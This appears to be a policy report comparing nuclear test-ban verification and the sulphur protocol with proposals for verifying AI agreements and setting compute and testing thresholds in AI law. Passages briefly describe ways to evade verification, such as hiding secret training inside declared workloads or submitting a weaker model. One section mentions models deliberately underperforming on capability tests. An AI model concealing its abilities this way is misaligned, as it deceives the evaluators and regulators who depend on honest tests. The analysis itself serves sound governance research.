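In a study published in Stockholm in 1969, seismologists from ten countries judged that instruments could easily detect explosions of 10 kilotons or more anywhere, and those of 1–10 kilotons in most regions. Smaller tests remained difficult to detect, especially if they were set off in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal, a technique called decoupling. Governments could have agreed then to ban all tests above a few kilotons, but they took another 27 years to adopt a comprehensive treaty.

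### Twenty years without a mandate to negotiate

Diplomats at the disarmament conference in Geneva had been inviting scientists to occasional meetings since 1958. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts.

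The Group of Scientific Experts' task was to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way to send the data quickly, and centres to process it. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) explains that such groups can study a subject and make recommendations but have no authority to negotiate a treaty. A government could therefore send a scientist without accepting any limit on its weapons. Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session and then joined, and China was taking part by 1986.

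In its March 1978 report, the group proposed more than 50 stations that would routinely send out a short summary of every signal, with details such as its time and strength. Countries could then ask for the full recording of any event that looked suspicious. This arrangement made sense when stations sent their results by telex at 80 bits a second. The experts then tested their ideas in three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

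| Trial | What countries exchanged | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly summaries, sent over the world weather service's network | 37 countries |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, processed at four experimental centres | 34 countries |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data, processed at one prototype centre near Washington | More than 50 countries |

The four centres in the 1991 trial were in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. For the third trial the group replaced them with a single centre in Arlington, which visiting scientists from many countries helped to run. The centre eventually received data from over 200 sites and catalogued 99,212 events. It was operating while diplomats wrote the treaty, so they could see what such a system produced.

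Politics affected even this technical work. In the 1984 trial, countries exchanged only summaries. In 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and the next trial included them. Faster communications would have made much the same change possible, but only if Moscow had been willing.

Formal negotiations on the comprehensive ban began in January 1994. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators "drew heavily" on the group's results. The treaty created a monitoring system with 50 main seismic stations and 120 supporting ones, similar to the 58 main and 93 supporting stations planned for the third trial. It also set up networks to detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material, all modelled on the seismic network. The prototype centre later transferred its software to the treaty's permanent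 data centre in Vienna.

Under the treaty, each member state decides for itself whether an event was a violation. The treaty organisation's staff collect and process the data, but states need their own experts to interpret them. NORSAR does this for Norway, and gave the foreign ministry detailed assessments of North Korea's six nuclear tests. It has also helped train specialists in Central Asia.

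### Measuring each other's bombs

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate had still not approved it in the 1980s, when American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Their evidence came from seismic measurements. Rock beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than rock beneath the American site in Nevada, so an analyst who applied the Nevada standard to both would overestimate the size of the Soviet explosions.

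The two governments agreed to settle the matter by measuring an explosion at each site. On 17 August 1988, a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The visitors lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed showed how powerful the explosion was. Both countries also recorded the explosions on seismographs, so they could check their long-distance estimates against a direct measurement.

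This Joint Verification Experiment let each side try its method on the other's territory before relying on it. In June 1990, the two presidents signed new rules that allowed such measurements for larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty 98–0 that September, and it came into force in December.

The experiment helped, because American objections had been about verification and the new rules dealt with them. But relations between the two countries were also improving quickly at the time, and the limit was easy to accept because both governments had promised to observe it since 1976. Even a very good experiment might not have won a unanimous vote for a treaty that banned all testing.

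### Did the science produce the treaty?

Members of the Group of Scientific Experts wrote most of its histories. Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all 20 years, and Console was a member from Italy. They naturally emphasise the group's achievements, so the dates are a useful check on their accounts.

The experts had a workable design by 1978. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were separately negotiating a comprehensive ban at the time, but those talks failed. Governments did not take up the design until the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers had political reasons to stop testing. A sceptic could add that the research let governments appear to make progress while they continued to test.

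Even so, the preparation probably saved time once the politics changed. The negotiators finished in under three years, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. If the diplomats had also needed to invent and test a global monitoring system, the political opportunity might have passed before they finished. VERTIC also argues that the group kept the idea of a ban alive when there was little or no interest in one.

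The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. Seismic monitoring could not resolve the second objection, because it was about American interests.

The first objection has weakened. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2002 that the monitoring system could confidently detect and identify explosions of 1 kiloton or more anywhere, if the tester made no special effort to hide them. A country that tried to hide a test could not be confident of concealing more than 1 or 2 kilotons. In 2012 another committee found that detection had improved substantially since 2002. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

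By August 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). But it can come into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. At least six of these nine had sent experts to the Geneva group (counting the Soviet Union for Russia). Years of shared technical work did not bring these states into the treaty, as we would expect if states' interests decide what they sign.

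The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not yet in force, and it detected all of North Korea's tests. By June 2025, the organisation had installed 301 of its 321 stations, and its total budget since 1997 had come to about $3.1 billion. However, states cannot demand on-site inspections, the part of verification that divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963, until the treaty takes effect.

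*Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) records that the five main nuclear powers have all declared a halt to testing since 1996. The halt is a benefit of a treaty with no legal force, though it may not last. In 2026 the United States was accusing China of testing, and VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, expected the large group of non-aligned states not to criticise China on the basis of American claims. Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* concludes that the capability to monitor a ban is proven but governments lack the political will.

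### Proposals for an AI version

On 28 July 2026, a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counts 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026). Like the Swedish proposal of 1976, it asks for the means of checking a limit before anyone has agreed to one.

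Daley, a Canadian professor, directly compares the Geneva group's work with what AI would need. He thinks the group is evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but he calls it an imperfect model because it took 20 years. His version would bring together government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists. They would test what a monitoring method can detect, which secrets it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning. To save time, they could start with parallel national or unofficial exercises and revise their methods in short cycles.

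Others look to the American programmes. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated project at one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, with help from the chip designer Nvidia. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* names Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as inspirations. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it would benefit from a programme like Vela.

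Chinese and Western specialists have also begun working on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues drew on past cooperation between the two countries to explore how each might check the other's safety commitments.

The official talks are more limited. After a summit in late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The channel was not yet operating by mid-November, but the US Treasury Secretary said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest technical exchange with no negotiation (*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce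 urgent AI risks* (2026)). Such a dialogue would have the same mandate as the Geneva group, but without the group's stations and trials it would produce much less.

### What the scientists would test

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors need to confirm that a model came from the code and data its developer reported, and that it has the properties the agreement requires. To rule out undeclared work, they need to confirm that known data centres are doing only what was declared and that no hidden data centres exist.

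One method works like an audit. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month, and its operator declares jobs that account for 240,000. The remaining 60,000 would be enough to train a secret model on 2,000 chips all month. Inspectors could estimate actual use from power meters, and check the results of the declared jobs by rerunning samples on a small cluster that both sides trust. A cheat might pad the declared jobs with useless work, so one open research problem is how to calculate the computation a job should need.

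Researchers have begun to build parts of this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an advanced Nvidia chip drew during different kinds of work, including training hidden within a declared job of answering users' requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could check it later. Amodo is preparing a trial of rerunning declared work on a rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks inside a research cluster for a government-funded team to attack, and the team will publish failures as well as successes.

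*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews chip tracking, inspections and export controls as measures against hidden computing. It covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary consumer chips could also be used to break an agreement. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and accepts that some may prove undesirable.

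Verification through whistleblowers and interviews could be ready soon, but Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness is unclear. The technical methods need much more work before they could withstand a determined state. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after about five years of serious effort. If that effort had begun in 2025, the methods would be ready around 2030.

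### Where AI differs

The Geneva group had one fairly narrow question. VERTIC considered setting up a similar group for nuclear disarmament and found the task harder to define, because it involved many kinds of material, equipment and facility. An AI group could avoid this difficulty by starting with a specific question, such as whether a rack of chips is training a model or only running one. Scientists could measure the power the chips use and the data they exchange, and repeat one another's experiments, as seismologists did.

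A treaty based on what models can do would be much harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, but there is no comparable instrument for a dangerous model. A state could also submit a weaker model for testing in place of the real one, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says future security techniques might catch this.

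Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring AI than it was for seismology. Seismologists can record waves from other countries without permission, and recordings of earthquakes reveal few secrets. Inspectors of a data centre need its owner's cooperation, and they may learn how a company trains its models or which chips do military work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying releases less data, leaving its rival with more doubts and a reason to demand more access. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could process sensitive data in a jointly checked data centre that reveals only whether the rules have been kept. Early trials could avoid most of the problem by using openly available models on rented chips.

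The seismologists' findings also stayed useful for decades, because the physics of explosions does not change. In AI, however, the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, so a technical group would have to keep revising what it looks for. Detection became easier for the Geneva group while the diplomats waited, because stations that once sent a few figures by telex were exchanging full recordings by satellite in 1991. With AI, the spread of untracked chips could make checking harder each year.

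Nuclear rivals could also accept limits partly because neither expected to become safe from the other's weapons. Daley points out that a country that hopes for a lasting lead in AI has little reason to let its rival monitor its training runs. That country would have to concede much less to join a technical group, since its scientists could take part without committing their government to anything.

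## Can experts supply the number? Compute and testing thresholds

Seismologists could tell governments how small a nuclear test their instruments would detect, but politicians chose the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty. Laws on frontier AI now set numerical thresholds too, usually for training computation. Under the main laws, a developer may train a model above the threshold but takes on extra duties, many of which concern information.

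### The numbers in law

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

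California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any developer above it must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. New York and Illinois have adopted the same two figures, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). South Korea uses 10²⁶ FLOP as one of three conditions (International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

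| Law | Training computation | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer can contest the presumption | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
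| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | Similar to New York's, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and a broad potential impact on basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks |

The penalties vary even more than the thresholds. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), while South Korea's maximum is about $20,000. When the Korean law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met the law's conditions (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this because most leading developers do not publish how much compute they use for training.

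### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The American states took their figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but state laws still use the number. South Korean officials also had the American figure in mind when they chose theirs.

There is more evidence of how these thresholds compared with existing models than of any danger they corresponded to. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, observed that no publicly known model had yet reached 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, the leading model when EU negotiators settled the AI Act in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figure. The EU therefore set its threshold just below the compute used for the best model of the day, while the United States set its threshold well above it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey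 on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, cite criticism that the existing thresholds lack an evidence-based justification.

The EU has explained its lower threshold more fully. Officials will usually treat a model as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties, if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and generates language, images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers typically use this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold reflects common practice and was never meant to mark a level of risk.

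A round number near the frontier is defensible if it is meant to pick out models for closer examination. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using training compute to identify the 10–20 most advanced models. They prefer compute to other measures because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so small companies escape the burden.

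### Working out the figure

A rule of thumb puts training computation at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

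6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is well above the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of this size, and Austria's regulator estimates its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A developer would need to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

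Officials can check the developer's reported compute against its hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they need about 104 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the cluster's electricity records showed 300 days of similar work, the developer would need to explain the difference.

California counts the original training run and any later training by the developer, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If the developer in the example used another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on this, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁶ and California's law would apply. The EU has a separate test for a company that modifies somebody else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the company may take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third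 of the original computation, which here would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How a fixed number ages

Barnett cited estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At the low end, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below California's line and only just above the EU's. At the high end, it would take only 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, below even the EU's lower line for general-purpose models.

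A government also has to decide what the threshold is for. It should rise as training runs get bigger if the aim is to cover the leading models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover every model above some level of ability. France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 there was also a practical case for raising it, because tens of models were about to cross it (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), many more than the 10–20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

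However, even at the threefold rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier. A higher threshold could therefore exempt models more capable than any that existed when the EU chose its number. Experts can work out how many models each threshold would cover and how capable those models are likely to be, but they cannot say which of the two aims the law should serve.

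### What training computation leaves out

The training total leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Suppose one person lets a model write 1,000 tokens while working on a problem and another lets it write 100,000. The second person uses roughly 100 times as much computation and may get a much better answer, but the training total used under the law is the same in both cases.

Erben and colleagues think this and other changes have weakened the link between a model's original training and its abilities. For example, a large model can now generate training material for a smaller one, and it is unclear which model's total should include the computation used to generate it. They suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to the finished model unless the rules specifically exclude it. Developers also update their models so often that it can be hard to say when an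 updated model counts as a new one.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission got its own advice on these questions from a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. Yet Erben and colleagues found that among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published much about its training methods. They had to base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with developers' employees, and they admitted that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

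### What a pass mark would rest on

A testing threshold avoids some of these problems because tests measure a model's ability directly, however the developer achieved it. None of the five laws in the table sets a pass mark. California requires large developers to explain how they define dangerous capabilities but leaves the definitions to them. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, under which they set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

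Companies mostly describe their own thresholds in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of 12 company policies. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Without a number, a court or a rival government would struggle to decide whether assistance was "meaningful".

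To set a number, experts would first have to identify a skill that an attacker lacks, as in a bottleneck assessment. They would then need a test of that skill and a reason to think that a particular score meant the model could supply the skill.

Chance also affects the result. Suppose a law bars the release of any model that succeeds at a set of hacking tasks at least half the time, and a model succeeds in 42 of 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 52%. The developer may release the model if the regulator has to prove that the true rate is at least 50%, but not if the developer has to prove that it is lower. With 168 successes in 400 attempts, the range would narrow to about 37–47%, and the model would pass under either rule.

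Doing more testing is much harder when the subjects are people. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the core tasks. If a law barred any model that doubled this rate, testers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual standard of statistical significance. A trial that size would be roughly four times as large as the largest public trial so far.

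### When a model fails the test

A success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. Even a much lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. With a success rate of one in 20, the chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts is about 90%. If each attempt cost $168, the median for a successful attack in AISI's hardest test, all 45 would cost about $7,600.

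Seven of the 12 company policies that METR reviewed included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, but users may still find better ways to do this after release.

A government can allow for some of this by setting the threshold below the level it is concerned about. Improving a model's tools and instructions once gained AISI nearly ten points. If that gain is typical, a government worried about a 50% success rate might require safeguards at 40%. But it has no similar basis for choosing a margin for deliberate underperformance, because nobody knows how much ability a model might conceal.

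Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the pass mark makes sense.

### What specialists agree on

In autumn 2024 Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take a survey on thresholds, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the other 111 were AI researchers outside that network. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

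They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They firmly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so (−0.42).

Opinions varied most on whether any threshold should use training computation, with an average score of 0.28. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using it to choose models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported this (0.79). This may be because companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, or because their staff know more about the measure's weaknesses, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

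No method for deciding how much risk is too much was a favourite. Expert opinion, standards from other dangerous industries and cost-benefit analysis all received lukewarm support, averaging about 0.6. The average was exactly zero on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be kept off the market. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of current risk estimates.

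The experts surveyed were not a random sample, and nobody asked them directly whether thresholds were a good idea. Their answers are also two years old. Still, if specialists had known of a scientifically established number for frontier AI in 2024, they would probably have disagreed much less about how to find one.

### A number built from science

The best precedent is the European sulphur protocol of 1994. The 1985 protocol had required the same 30% cut from every member, wherever its pollution landed. For the 1994 protocol, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model built near Vienna at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which countries on both sides of the Cold War had founded.

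The method depended on each ecosystem's "critical load", which is the most pollution it can receive without significant harm, as far as scientists currently know. A lake on limestone has a higher critical load for acid than a lake on granite because limestone neutralises the acid. Scientists in each country estimated these loads and combined them into a map of Europe.

A European monitoring programme then calculated how much of each country's sulphur fell on each square of the map. The RAINS model added the cost of reducing emissions in each country. Negotiators could choose an environmental goal, and the model found the cheapest set of national cuts that achieved it.

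The goal itself was a choice, not a scientific result. The map used loads that would protect 95% of the ecosystems in each square and leave the most sensitive 5% at risk. In some places even the strictest available controls could not bring pollution down to those loads, so governments aimed to close 60% of the gap. To use invented figures, if a forest received 20 kg of sulphur per hectare a year and could tolerate 5 kg, the gap would be 15 kg. Closing 60% of it would mean a cut of 9 kg, leaving 11 kg, still more than twice what the forest could tolerate.

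| Question | What scientists supplied | What people had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| How much sulphur is harmful? | Critical loads for soils and lakes | To protect 95% of ecosystems |
| Where does it come from? | Each country's share of the pollution in each square | Nothing further |
| How far should it fall? | The cost and effect of each option | To close 60% of the gap |
| Who should cut? | The cheapest division between countries | National targets and dates |

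Governments also bargained over the final targets, and some accepted weaker or later ones than the model suggested. Britain agreed to cut its emissions from their 1980 level by 50% by 2000, 70% by 2005 and 80% by 2010. The science still let each government see what a concession would cost and which forests and lakes it would affect. National scientists had supplied much of the data, so governments had people at home who could check the results.

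Frontier AI has no equivalent of a critical load. Chemists could measure a lake's acidity and knew how it affected fish, but AI researchers have only a rough idea of how training compute affects dangerous abilities and know even less about how those abilities lead to harm.

Governments could still copy part of the method. For each proposed threshold, their experts could estimate how many models and developers it would cover, what compliance would cost, and how soon better methods would let developers reach the same capability with computation below the threshold. These estimates would not identify a safe level of computation, but negotiators could at least use them to compare 10²⁵ with 10²⁶ instead of relying on habit.

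### Revising the number

A government's own experts are probably most useful after the first threshold has been set. When an EU developer argues that its model is harmless despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, someone at the AI Office has to be able to repeat the tests and estimate their error.

Experts can also recommend a better number or a different measure, but someone must have the authority to act on their advice. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. But only the legislature can change the number. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a new state body set it from 2027, according to the California State Assembly.

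The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but in April the Commission had still not committed to a change. Being able to change the threshold quickly does not help much if officials cannot agree whether its purpose is to protect the public from dangerous models or to reduce paperwork for European companies.

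Legislators would face a similar choice even with perfect estimates. California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it sets no minimum probability. If experts found that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident each year, they could explain how they got that figure and how wrong it might be. Legislators would still have to decide whether the model's benefits were worth the risk, and people who stood to gain from the model might answer differently from those it could harm.
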